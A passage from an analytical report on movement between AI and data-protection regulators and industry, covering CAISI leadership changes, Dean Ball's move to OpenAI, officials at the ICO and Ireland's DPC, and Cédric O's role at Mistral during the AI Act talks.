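Transformer describes two leaders at the UK institute who have also held other government jobs. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 the institute took on an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. Companies may be keener to hire engineers who know how to break a model's safeguards than people in leadership posts. Engineers' moves seldom make the news, although British staff who leave for companies are subject to the civil service's rules on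 outside jobs.

### Dean Ball and the AI Action Plan

Dean Ball worked on policy and never ran model tests. As a senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, he was a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. He left for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and said in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, reported that he would start on 6 July as head of a new team, Strategic Futures, under the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon.

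Ball wrote that the team would cover "public-facing policy (for example, proposals for legislation)" as well as governance inside the company, according to *Dean Ball*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group. He therefore moved between similar jobs, from drafting the government's AI strategy to drafting, about a year later, proposals that a company would like the government to adopt.

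In Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), Ball called frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, "a new kind of institution under the sun" and said he wanted to help shape one while it was young. He chose OpenAI for its "talent density" and because many of the key breakthroughs of recent years had come from there. Axios noted that he often criticised both the industry and the government in public. *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), from his former colleagues at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the move good news for American leadership in AI. He stayed on at the foundation as a non-resident senior fellow.

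The Action Plan isn't a technical standard, but it influenced which standards and tests came next. It instructed CAISI to study Chinese models and, where appropriate, publish evaluations of how closely they follow Communist Party talking points, as Khanna (2026) quotes it in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. Unflattering reports on Chinese competitors benefit OpenAI, but they benefit every other American developer equally. The administration also regards China as its main rival in AI, so it had reason to give this instruction without OpenAI suggesting it.

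Ball's case raises the same concern about agenda-setting that Cox and Thomas had about the SEC. The plan is unlikely to contain a clause that only OpenAI would want, because a national strategy sets priorities that whole industries share. It might be possible to trace which topics were added or dropped between drafts, and who asked for the changes. Ball's time at a think tank between government and OpenAI weakens the case that the job was a reward, since the unspoken custom De Chiara and Schwarz describe works best when officials can see colleagues move straight from office to the company.

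His public writing is another possible explanation for the hire. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position might well want someone who can understand and explain how Washington thinks about AI. Employers can learn how a person thinks from a long record of published opinions at least as easily as from a government document with several authors.

### Collin Burns, Chris Fall and the opposite worry

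People also move from companies into government, which raises the concern that they will favour their old employer. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but dropped him within days.

Accounts differ on whether he had started the job. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that he was still onboarding when the department picked someone else. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote that the administration ousted him four days into his tenure, and Transformer also reported four days.

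Accounts also differ on why Burns left. A department official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. According to Goldman, unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment. The Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Defense Secretary had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

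An ordinary conflict-of-interest rule would have produced a different result. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, kept his senior post at CAISI. Their cases differed, since a director has more influence than a head of AI safety and Burns's ties were more recent. But if the Post was right, the objection was to one company that the White House was quarrelling with, and a past job elsewhere in the industry might not have mattered.

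Burns left before he could make any important decision, so his case is not evidence of whether people from industry are lenient with their former employers. It does show that CAISI staff had a more immediate worry than a future employer, which was the White House. A tester who wrote a favorable report on Anthropic in the spring of 2026 might have improved the chance of a job there some day, but would have risked displeasing the White House immediately. A harsh report would have carried less risk with the White House but might have hurt the tester's job prospects at Anthropic. Anyone who searches the evaluations for signs of a quid pro quo would have to allow for pressure from the White House, which changed direction as its quarrel with Anthropic did.

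His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. He had not recently worked for an AI developer he might favour. He resigned on 20 July, after three months, and Arvind Raman, the new NIST director, took over as acting head. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the department had always intended the appointment to be temporary. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reported that nobody had given a reason. Khanna's letter cited press reports that the White House had forced out both Fall and Burns, and asked Lutnick to justify the removals by 1 September. The department's and Khanna's accounts cannot both be complete, and neither mentions a company job.

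The director also decided little during Fall's time in office. When the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, CAISI appears to have tested the models days before they went offline, and Fall held technical meetings with the company. Yet Transformer found that the outcome depended on a contest among people close to the president, including the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff. Employers have little reason to reward a lenient director whose findings do not affect the outcome, and more reason to cultivate the people in that contest.

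In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and his national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A promotion like this can influence an official's work as much as a company's job offer can. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that closer White House control could lead officials to alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. If that happened, companies would get lenient reports without having to hire officials. Others thought being near the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

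### Two counts of where officials went

Individual cases are weak evidence of how common these moves are. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on government, has tried to count them. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), first published on 3 August, lists more than 100 former senior Biden officials who have joined companies in the AI industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon.

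The researchers searched for former executive branch employees who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards. They judged seniority by title and scope of work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. They kept only firms that depend heavily on AI, but defined these broadly to include chip makers, defence contractors, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients and investment firms that prominently back AI start-ups.

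The group says it expects these people to hold power in a future Democratic administration and wants to show how AI companies are hedging their bets on the party. It concedes that some career officials may have lost their posts in the 2025 cuts, but argues that plenty of jobs exist outside AI and that choosing to build AI companies' political power is revealing. That may be a fair comment on the officials' politics, but it isn't evidence about what they did in office, and most senior officials in any administration never write a rule about AI.

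The count also has no denominator. If the pool were 4,000 people, roughly the number of posts a president fills by political appointment, 100 moves would be 2.5 per cent. The true pool is larger, because the list includes senior career staff and people came and went over four years, so the share could be smaller. But the researchers found people through targeted searches and must have missed some. Without a figure for earlier administrations, or for how many officials joined banks or law firms, nobody can tell whether 100 is high. AI companies were also growing very fast in 2025 and 2026, and a fast-growing industry hires more people of every background.

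Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, from October 2026, follows a defined group of 27 former chief AI officers of federal agencies, whether or not they joined AI companies. It finds that the post mostly reinforced their existing careers and seldom redirected them.

This fits the selection explanation, in which people end up where they were already heading. So does the way agencies filled the post. The housing department, for instance, gave the title to its chief financial officer, Vinay Singh, as Axios reported when agencies were making their first appointments. A finance official who takes on AI for a year or two and then returns to finance has strengthened the career they already had.

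But an officer who came from a technology company and went back to one has also reinforced a career, and might have favoured the company throughout. The finding helps show whether the post leads to new kinds of work, but not how many officers already had careers in industry. Chief AI officers are also mainly responsible for how their own agencies use AI. They may influence contracts, which matter to developers, but they seldom write standards for the industry. The group is small, at 27 people, but because it is complete it is more informative here than a long, open-ended list.

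### Reasons to leave that have nothing to do with favours

Officials had unusually strong reasons to leave in 2025. In February, reporters learned that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's about 3,400 employees, targeting those still on probation. Federal employees typically spend their first year on probation, with little job protection. Meyer explained that most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new.

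The same thing happened across government. About a quarter of federal job advertisements for AI specialists dated from 2024 onward, so many of the people hired were still on probation when the cuts began, according to Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*. The federal workforce shrank by about 250,000 through dismissals and resignations. Dismissed AI specialists will look for work where their skills are in demand, which in 2025 was mostly at companies. A list of former officials in industry includes both these people and those who had planned the move for years, and only the second group could have adjusted their work to suit a future employer.

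Money is the other obvious reason officials leave. When federal agencies began appointing chief AI officers, the post paid at most $212,100, while the median package for the equivalent private job was around $300,000, according to Glassdoor data reported by Axios. The lowest private salary in the database was higher than the federal maximum. These figures date from about late 2023. Leading AI developers can pay specialists far more, partly in shares.

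The older pay gap is 87,900 dollars a year, or 439,500 dollars over five years, ignoring tax and interest. If leniency raised an official's chance of such a job by two percentage points, as in the invented example earlier, it would be worth about 8,800 dollars. Most people would not risk a career for that, though the sum could be many times larger if the package included shares in the developer. More importantly, the pay gap attracts strict officials as well as lenient ones, so it is a reason to expect many to leave but not evidence of which ones were lenient.

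### How someone could test the evaluations

Both counts track careers, so neither can show whether an official's guidelines or evaluations differed according to the job that came next. Model evaluations would be better to study, because each one concerns a named developer, as a patent application concerns a named firm. A researcher would need to know who worked on each evaluation and when, and which of them later joined a developer. The researcher could then use the design of the patent study, replacing examiners with testers and patent grants with the severity of reports.

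The UK institute examines many of the same models, so its findings offer a second check. If American testers missed a serious weakness that British testers found, and one of the Americans later joined that developer, that would deserve an inquiry. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from CAISI. That gap proves little on its own, because CAISI has a fraction of the British staff and budget and would probably have found less at both companies even with disinterested testers.

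Forty-odd evaluations and a handful of departures would be a weak test even with full records, and less is now public. In May 2026 the Commerce Department took down a section of its website describing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reported that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessment reports in June, and ABC News reported that the centre was still withholding its research in November. The exceptions include an assessment listed by NIST of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, and a July assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, which CAISI and the UK institute made together and Khanna cites. Chinese developers are unlikely to hire American officials, so these reports could serve only as a baseline for how strict testers are when they have no prospect of a job with the developer.

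The stakes could rise if Congress passes a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would have the centre license the private organisations that audit AI developers, and would require the leading developers to use a licensed auditor. The centre's staff would then decide which firms got a commercially valuable licence, and those firms would be natural employers for anyone who knew how the licences worked.

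## Data protection regulators in Ireland and the United Kingdom

A data protection authority can fine an AI company or order it to stop what it is doing, which the American and British testing bodies cannot do. Its guidance covers the personal data that developers use to train models and the automated decisions that other companies make with those models.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law since 2018, gives Ireland an outsized share of this work. A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the authority in the country where it has its European base. The privacy campaign group noyb points out that this is Ireland for most large American technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Meta.

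In September 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the European Data Protection Board how the GDPR applies to AI models. The Board, on which the national authorities sit, answered that December that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, only if the chance of anyone extracting a real person's data from it, or obtaining such data by querying it, is insignificant. Developers may rely on their own "legitimate interests" instead of asking for consent, but the interest must be lawful, the data must be necessary for it, and people's rights must not outweigh it. Unlawful training can make later use of a model unlawful, unless the model is anonymous.

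The opinion is a general rule that needed support from many countries' authorities, and it leaves those authorities to judge whether each model is anonymous. For models made by Meta or Google, the Irish commissioners mostly make that judgment. A commissioner who wanted to please a company would therefore have more freedom in deciding whether its model was anonymous than in wording the opinion.

### Elizabeth Denham and Baker McKenzie

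Elizabeth Denham headed the ICO as the UK's Information Commissioner from 2016 until 30 November 2021. Two days after she left, the law firm Baker McKenzie announced that she would join it in January as a consultant. The firm had defended Facebook against her office, according to Computer Weekly's *UK privacy chief denies conflict of interest in new role*.

That case concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data through an app. In October 2018 the ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the most the law then allowed. Facebook appealed but settled a year later, paying the full sum without accepting liability and keeping documents that the ICO had disclosed during the appeal. In January 2021 Denham told MPs that, because of a confidential arrangement with Facebook, she could say only in private whether the company had contacted her office about its promised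 audit of apps.

Facebook still paid the full fine, so any favour in the settlement lay in gaining confidentiality and avoiding a tribunal ruling on whether it had broken the law. But the ICO had its own reason to settle. After Facebook alleged bias, a tribunal had told the ICO in June 2019 to hand over material about how it had reached its decision. The settlement also came more than two years before the new job.

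Denham's general rules are harder to connect to the firm. In June 2021, less than six months before Denham left, the ICO issued an opinion that set a high bar for using live facial recognition in public places. The quid pro quo hypothesis would predict the most leniency in those months. The policing minister later wanted the ICO to amend the opinion after the Facewatch case.

The regulatory-schooling hypothesis fits better. Under Denham, the ICO wrote the Age Appropriate Design Code, which sets standards for online services that children are likely to use. Companies had to comply from September 2021, and that December she told Computer Weekly that she would advise the firm's clients on complying, which meant selling knowledge of a rule she had issued. However, Parliament had ordered the ICO to write the code, so she can't have invented the need for it. Clients would also want her advice on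 a new code whether it was simple or complex.

Denham said that she saw no conflict of interest, and that the firm would keep her from contacting or making representations to the ICO for at least a year. According to The Global Legal Post, she told Politico that this was a term of her contract. She had also accepted two civil society roles. Estelle Massé of the campaign group Access Now asked whether Denham had been negotiating with the firm while investigating its clients. Neither Denham nor the firm gave a date for any negotiations in their reported replies, so the most important fact is missing, as it is for Porter and Sampson.

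### Simon McDougall and the advertising inquiry

Simon McDougall ran the ICO's work on technology from October 2018 to July 2021, according to The Org's *Simon McDougall*. He led its inquiry into real-time bidding, the automated auction that sells advertising space within milliseconds as a web page loads. Each auction may send details about the visitor to hundreds of bidders. In January 2022 ZoomInfo, an American company that sells business people's contact details, hired him as its first chief compliance officer, according to Daily Research News Online's *ZoomInfo Hires Former ICO Exec as Compliance Officer* (2022).

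McDougall wrote in *ICO Adtech update report published following industry engagement* (2019) that advertising companies were using sensitive personal data without the explicit consent the law requires, and he gave the industry six months to start changing. After the six months, he wrote in *Adtech* (2020) that some firms had "their heads firmly in the sand" and must now prepare for the ICO to use its wider powers.

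The ICO then paused the inquiry during the pandemic, saying it did not want to put "undue pressure on any industry" (Digital Watch's *UK data protection authority pauses its investigation into RTB*). After the inquiry resumed in 2021, Johnny Ryan, then at the browser company Brave, complained that the ICO had not used a single statutory power in thirty months (ITPro's *ICO restarts AdTech probe following threats of legal action*). The ICO also closed the complaint that had prompted much of the work, which an academic and the director of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, had brought. The group went to the Upper Tribunal, which refused in November 2021 to make the ICO reopen the complaint. By then the ICO had started to use formal powers against some companies, according to Open Rights Group's *Our Adtech challenge*, but the ICO did not name them.

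McDougall warned the industry, took no formal action that the public could see, and went to work for a data company. The inquiry's course after he left makes this look less suspicious. The ICO later investigated several data management platforms, companies that combine information about people's online activity. In January 2026 it told them it would take no further action because their practices had improved, according to its *Online tracking strategy update* (2026). In May the ICO (2026) advised the government on allowing some online advertising without consent, and it linked the project to its commitments on economic growth.

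McDougall's job at ZoomInfo can hardly explain why the ICO was still avoiding penalties for these companies four and a half years after he left. The ICO's preference for persuasion, and later the government's wish for growth, would explain its approach both during his time there and afterwards. A harsher start in 2020 might still have led the ICO to act differently later, but only its internal papers could show whether McDougall argued for a harsher start.

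McDougall also oversaw guidance on AI. The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, published advice on explaining AI decisions in May 2020, and in July the ICO published broader guidance on AI and data protection. In *ICO launches guidance on AI and data protection*, McDougall credited Reuben Binns and the ICO's AI team with two years of research and consultation on the broader text. McDougall is now ZoomInfo's chief strategist for privacy and AI, a post that includes advising on government relations, according to Bristows' *Simon McDougall*. His expertise is clearly valuable to the company, but it was already valuable before he wrote any rules, because he had worked on privacy at consulting firms since about 2000.

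McDougall said in an interview published by ZoomInfo that he joined the company because it treated privacy as a competitive advantage. He later described its business as much less risky than one that does a lot of profiling (LaCasse, in *Member Spotlight*).

### Helen Dixon and the firm that acted for Meta

Helen Dixon led the DPC from 2014 to 2024. She then became a commissioner at Ireland's communications regulator and stepped down in February 2025. In March 2026 she joined the Dublin law firm Mason Hayes & Curran as a consultant, and her work there covers AI regulation. Philip Nolan led the firm's work for Meta in major proceedings over international data transfers, according to Legal 500's *Mason Hayes & Curran Professional Services Ltd*. He also heads the team that Dixon joined.

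In May 2023, with Dixon in charge, the DPC issued its largest fine, €1.2 billion, to Meta for illegally sending Europeans' data to the United States. Meta appealed. The DPC had proposed ordering Meta to suspend the transfers without a fine, but the European Data Protection Board overruled it. The fine is therefore weak evidence of the strictness that would fit the human-capital hypothesis.

The Irish cases are unusually informative because the DPC must send its draft decisions about companies that operate across Europe to the other authorities concerned, so its judgment can be compared with theirs. If they can't agree, the Board decides. The Board intervened several times over fines and sanctions, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Helen Dixon to leave DPC role in February*, and the record suggests that under Dixon the DPC was more lenient towards technology companies than its counterparts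 wanted. Her office also went to court to contest the Board's instruction to investigate Meta's use of sensitive data, arguing that the Board had no power to give it. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in January 2025.

Ryan, by now at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), mentioned that lawsuit and Dixon's new job together when he announced his evidence to a parliamentary committee on his account, johnnyryan (2026). He called Mason Hayes & Curran Meta's primary law firm. The comparison with other authorities shows that the DPC was milder but not why, so the connection is only suggestive. Simon McGarr, a solicitor, told RTÉ of a perception that Ireland regulates lightly because technology companies matter so much to its economy, an explanation that would apply to any commissioner.

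One possible test is whether the DPC's decisions changed after Dixon left. In July 2024, five months after her departure, the DPC circulated a draft decision against LinkedIn, which led to a €310 million fine, and no other authority objected. Her successors may have been stricter, or the DPC may have learned from the Board's earlier rulings what the other authorities would accept.

The timing also weakens the case against Dixon. Her first job after the DPC was another public post, which she won in an open competition, and she joined the law firm two years later. When she left the DPC, the justice minister said it had issued two-thirds of the fines across Europe in the previous year, according to The Irish Times' *Outgoing Data Protection Commissioner Helen Dixon set to move to ComReg* (2023). Mason Hayes & Curran says in *Introducing Helen Dixon as Global Digital Regulatory Consultant* that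 she will not advise on any matter she helped to decide at either regulator.

### Niamh Sweeney's move from Meta to the regulator

Niamh Sweeney moved in the other direction, from industry to regulator. She worked at Meta from 2015 to 2021, first as head of public policy for Facebook in Ireland and then as WhatsApp's policy director for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. She then worked at the payments company Stripe and a communications firm, Milltown Partners. In September 2025 the Irish government named her as the third data protection commissioner, for five years from 13 October. Earlier commissioners had all come from the public sector, according to McGarr.

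On 28 October the ICCL complained to the European Commission that Ireland had failed to safeguard independence and impartiality in the selection, and that the technology industry might read the appointment as "a signal of impunity", as reported in The Irish Times' *ICCL submits complaint to European Commission over appointment of Niamh Sweeney*. Much of the complaint concerned the interview panel, which the ICCL said had no technical experts and only one member with data protection expertise, a lawyer for large technology companies. A rival candidate had also lodged an official complaint about the lawyer's presence, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Outrage' as former tech giant lobbyist appointed to Data Protection Commission*.

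The Department of Justice replied that it was "fully satisfied" with the process. The independent Public Appointments Service had run an open competition and recommended Sweeney, and Irish law requires the government to appoint on that recommendation. The European Commission answered on the day of the complaint that it was "not empowered to take action" on such appointments, according to RTÉ's *European Commission has 'no powers' to intervene in Sweeney appointment*.

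Ryan disputed this, citing the Commission's earlier action against Belgium. In 2021 the Commission objected that some members of the Belgian authority held other roles connected to the government while they were regulating. That precedent applies less clearly to Sweeney, who had left Meta four years before she took office.

Later reports that the Commission was asking Ireland for more information about her were wrong. The ICCL had misread a Commission letter of 19 November about a separate complaint, which concerned a directive on collective lawsuits, and it admitted the mistake (RTÉ's *ICCL accepts error over letter from European Commission*). The Commission's public answer therefore remained its spokesperson's refusal in October.

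In posts as johnnyryan, Ryan said he told the parliamentary committee in March 2026 that the selection criteria had favoured general management and that the interviews spent only ten minutes on expertise. If so, the process was a poor way to choose a strong enforcer, whether or not anyone favoured Meta. But Ryan is a committed critic and was also the whistleblower in the British advertising case, so his complaints about the two countries are not independent.

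Bracy's *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment* reports that Sweeney told a 2026 conference of privacy professionals in Washington that the scrutiny was appropriate. She said the three commissioners had agreed on her first day that she would "absent" herself from decisions relating to Meta or Stripe, and from related matters that arose while she worked there. She also said that she brought distinct skills and would like more people from industry to join regulators.

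Her wording does not make clear whether the recusal covers every decision about Meta or only matters from 2015 to 2021. The narrower version would keep her out of the disputes over Meta's largest fines, but would let her rule on the company's training of AI models on Europeans' public posts, a plan the DPC examined in 2024 and 2025. Neither version clearly covers guidance on training data for all companies, which would affect Meta as much as many decisions about Meta alone. Commissioners also decide how to divide staff and time among cases, and noyb objected partly because she would be managing the regulator that pursues Meta.

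The DPC's leverage over companies depends on that management. It had imposed more than €4 billion in fines but collected only about €20 million, or 0.5 per cent. noyb takes this as evidence that Ireland does not really enforce the law. Sweeney explained that Irish courts must confirm a fine before the DPC can collect it, and that 13 of its 15 completed large inquiries were in litigation. Since the backlog predates Sweeney, we could not infer anything about her loyalties from a low collection rate in the next year or two.

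### Loyalty to a past employer and hope of a future one

An official who hopes for an industry job has a reason to please the future employer until the offer arrives, because the employer can still withhold it. A past employer has already given its reward, so any favour towards it comes from gratitude, friendships, shares the official still owns, or beliefs picked up at work. These may fade with time, or may never have existed. *Former Twitter executive to become State's next online safety commissioner* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Ireland chose Sinéad McSweeney for the post in November 2026, and that she had settled a High Court action against Twitter in 2022. The lawsuit is a reason to doubt that she would be loyal to the company.

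An official's past jobs are also public when she starts, so colleagues can keep her off cases involving her former employers. But nobody could have told Denham in 2018 to avoid cases involving a firm that would hire her three years later.

In principle, this makes Sweeney's case the easier one to study. A researcher could compare how the DPC treated Meta and other companies before and after 13 October 2025, using other national authorities' objections as a benchmark. But if she recuses herself properly, she will not take part in the decisions that would have been most revealing, which leaves general guidance and the choice of what to investigate. She may also want to return to industry when her term ends in 2030. Hope of a future job and loyalty to a former employer would then push her the same way, and a researcher could not separate their effects.

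It is hard to test whether job prospects influenced Denham and Dixon because a law firm has many clients. An official hoping for a job at a firm might go easy on companies it represented, so the right comparison is between cases in which the firm acted and similar cases in which it did not. The patent study had enough decisions for this comparison, but a data protection regulator decides only a few large cases, usually with a team.

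### What the GDPR requires

Article 52 of the GDPR requires each authority to act with complete independence. Its members must stay free from outside influence, take no instructions, and hold no incompatible occupation during their term. Article 53 requires a transparent appointment procedure, and members must have the qualifications, experience and skills to do the job, particularly in data protection.

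The ICCL cited both articles, according to the Law Society Gazette's *ICCL complains to EU about DPC appointment* (2025), but neither article mentions past employment. The ICCL's demand that regulators be "above any suspicion of partiality" echoes a 2010 judgment of the EU's highest court, but that case was about German governments' supervision of their data protection authorities, not former jobs. The ICCL also said that Sweeney appeared to have no technical, legal or investigative expertise, and this argument has a firmer basis in the text of the articles. One could reply that six years of policy work for Facebook and WhatsApp, during which the GDPR took effect, is experience of data protection, though on the side of the companies being regulated.

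Article 54 requires each state to set rules by law for members and staff, including prohibitions on incompatible occupations and benefits "during and after the term of office", and to bind them to professional secrecy after they leave. It does not define which later jobs are incompatible or set the length of a ban, so a state can do very little and still argue that it has complied.

The UK did very little to restrict the jobs commissioners take after leaving office. Section 132 of its Data Protection Act, passed in 2018 when the GDPR still bound the UK, makes it a crime for current or former commissioners and staff to disclose confidential information without authority. When Denham left, the ICO told Computer Weekly there were "no restrictions on the work the former commissioner can undertake". She did not need approval from the committee that advises on former officials' jobs, because ICO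 employees are not civil servants. Her year without contact came from her contract with Baker McKenzie, which the firm could presumably have changed or left out.

Section 15 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 provides for up to three commissioners, each chosen through an open competition. On their conduct, Sweeney pointed to provisions in that Act and to general laws on ethics, lobbying and official secrets. The lobbying law restricts certain former officials from lobbying their old colleagues for one year. Dixon joined Mason Hayes & Curran 13 months after leaving the communications regulator, so a one-year limit would have expired by then. Her promise not to advise on her old cases goes further, but it is public only as an undertaking by the firm. Outsiders have no obvious way to check it, because a consultant's advice to clients is confidential.

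## A French minister, Mistral and the European Union's AI Act

The Irish and British regulators mostly applied laws that other people had written, whereas Cédric O negotiated such laws when he was France's digital minister. In April 2023, eleven months after leaving office, he co-founded Mistral AI, a French developer of large language models, and he advised it on public affairs until February 2024. EU negotiators settled the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, while he was advising Mistral.

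Mistral did not exist when O was a minister, so he cannot have gone easy on it in the hope of a job. The quid pro quo hypothesis could apply only in a looser form, in which he favoured technology companies generally because one might hire him later. The more serious worry is how he used his government contacts and knowledge after leaving office.

### O's part in France's position

O advised the president and the prime minister on the digital economy from 2017 and became secretary of state for digital affairs in March 2019. According to a biography from the Prairie Institute, a French AI research centre, he supervised France's European negotiations on digital regulation and played a key role in two EU laws on online platforms and markets.

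His part in the AI Act is harder to establish. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, and O has said that talks on it began while he was a minister. In the first half of 2022, France chaired the Council, where member governments negotiate. In May, shortly before O left office, France circulated draft obligations for general-purpose AI systems, which can serve many uses. The chair drafts compromises for 27 governments, so the draft is poor evidence of what O himself wanted.

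### The conditions on his later work

Former French ministers need clearance from the transparency authority, the HATVP, for paid work in a company during their first three years out of office. O asked about starting a consultancy. The authority agreed in June 2022, on conditions set out in the HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022):

- He could not work for, advise or invest in any company that he had supervised, signed contracts with or made decisions about as a minister in the previous three years.
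- Until 20 May 2025 he could not lobby the ministries responsible for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs, or sell them services.
- He could not lobby ministers who had served with him, or certain former ministerial staff, until three years after they had stopped working together.

The first condition did not apply to Mistral, because O could not have supervised a company that did not yet exist. The lobbying conditions applied to his work for Mistral, but their wording did not cover the president's staff, the European Commission, members of the European Parliament or other governments. O could also argue in public and brief colleagues at Mistral who were free to meet ministers.

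The authority advised, but did not require, O to consult it before taking a client or a stake in the digital sector. It did require a new application for any new professional activity. O held his Mistral shares through his consultancy, Nopeunteo, so Mistral could count either as an investment by a business the authority had already approved or as a new activity. The authority did not specify which in its decision.

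In June 2024 the HATVP confirmed that it had opened a file on Cédric O, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). Three months later, the HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) cleared his plan to run an education company and found that the move cast no doubt on whether he had avoided conflicts of interest in office. Its *Délibération n° 2023-243 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) had reached the same finding about a seat on a training company's strategic board. None of the three decisions mentions Mistral, so they don't establish whether his work there was proper.

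### His case against regulating models

On 30 June 2023, Cédric O and more than 150 executives signed an open letter opposing the European Parliament's version of the AI Act. The Parliament wanted to impose duties on every developer of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. The signatories warned that this would damage Europe's competitiveness.

In May 2026, O explained his reasoning under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into dependence on foreign technology. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), he argued that the law should regulate uses rather than the technology itself. He said that no law regulates hammers, but the law forbids hitting people with them. A developer that trains a very large model has the same duties whether customers use it to study clouds, develop medicines or recommend cat videos. He added that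 Mistral could afford the lawyers but small start-ups could not.

Cyrielle Chatelain, who led the questioning, replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike. Regulating only uses also has a practical drawback, because a company that buys access to a model usually cannot inspect how the developer trained it. The buyer would bear the legal burden for faults that only the developer could find.

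The Act presumes that its extra duties apply to models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023. Few small start-ups spend that much. O reasonably countered that training powerful models will keep getting easier, but the Commission can change the threshold. He also told the inquiry that developers above the threshold must seek authorisation, whereas the Act requires them to notify the Commission.

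His critics cared more about who was making the argument. In government question time, the centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O and Mistral of trying to weaken the law, PYMNTS reported. *Portes tournantes*, a study of the revolving door by the French watchdog Observatoire des multinationales, listed him first among former ministers whose moves into business had caused an outcry. Chatelain suggested to O that people speak differently for a state and for a company. He answered that his positions had not changed "one iota" and offered to send her quotations from his time in office.

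He also said that the rules he had publicly opposed appeared only in September 2023, which does not fit with his signing the open letter in June. He may have meant the special tier for the most powerful models, which negotiators worked out that autumn. Even if his views never changed, that would answer only the charge that Mistral bought his opinion. The company could still have gained from having a former minister express it, and O, as a shareholder, stood to gain if it did.

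His testimony also includes evidence that he was sincere. He regretted that the EU had postponed duties for high-risk AI, including AI for children, and wanted some of those duties to be tougher. His new company sells AI education products to parents, so those duties would cost him money.

### The November 2023 paper and the final text

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper asking negotiators to replace binding rules for foundation models with compulsory self-regulation, but the final Act kept binding rules for these models.

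| | Joint paper, November 2023 | AI Act as adopted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for all developers | Publish "model cards" describing each model, under codes of conduct | Keep technical documents, inform companies that build on the model, respect copyright, summarise the training data |
| Extra duties for the most powerful models | None | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model |
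| Penalties | None at first | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Role of codes | The main form of regulation | A voluntary way to show compliance |

The three governments failed to prevent binding duties, penalties or the separate tier, which O disliked most. But the heavier duties fall on far fewer developers than the Parliament had proposed in June, and developers who release their models openly are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model poses a systemic risk. Mistral had released open models, but so had Meta and many others.

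The public record does not trace any of these changes to O. No public document shows him or Mistral proposing wording that French officials then adopted. Other explanations are at least as plausible. The French government wanted a national AI champion whether or not a former minister owned part of one, and Germany had its own model developer, Aleph Alpha. The paper also asked for the codes to bind small European developers as well as large American ones, which would be a surprising request from Mistral.

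The HATVP's conditions complicate any search for evidence of O's influence. If he obeyed them, he did not lobby the ministries that prepared France's position, and any influence he had came through public argument or channels the conditions left open. If he broke them, the evidence would show a breach, but no finding of one has been published. O probably helped make opposition to the rules respectable in Paris, but that is a guess about the political climate and would be hard to test even if the files were open.

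### How a standard gets legal force

The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level, but does not define that level. A company could decide for itself what is acceptable and defend that decision, or follow a harmonised standard, a European standard written at the Commission's request.

The Commission sends its request to CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are national standards organisations. They gave the AI work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Its experts write a draft, anyone may comment on it during a public enquiry, and the national members vote. The Commission then checks the result against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities must presume that a system meeting the standard complies with the requirements the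 standard covers, which is called the presumption of conformity. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that a draft has no such effect before publication.

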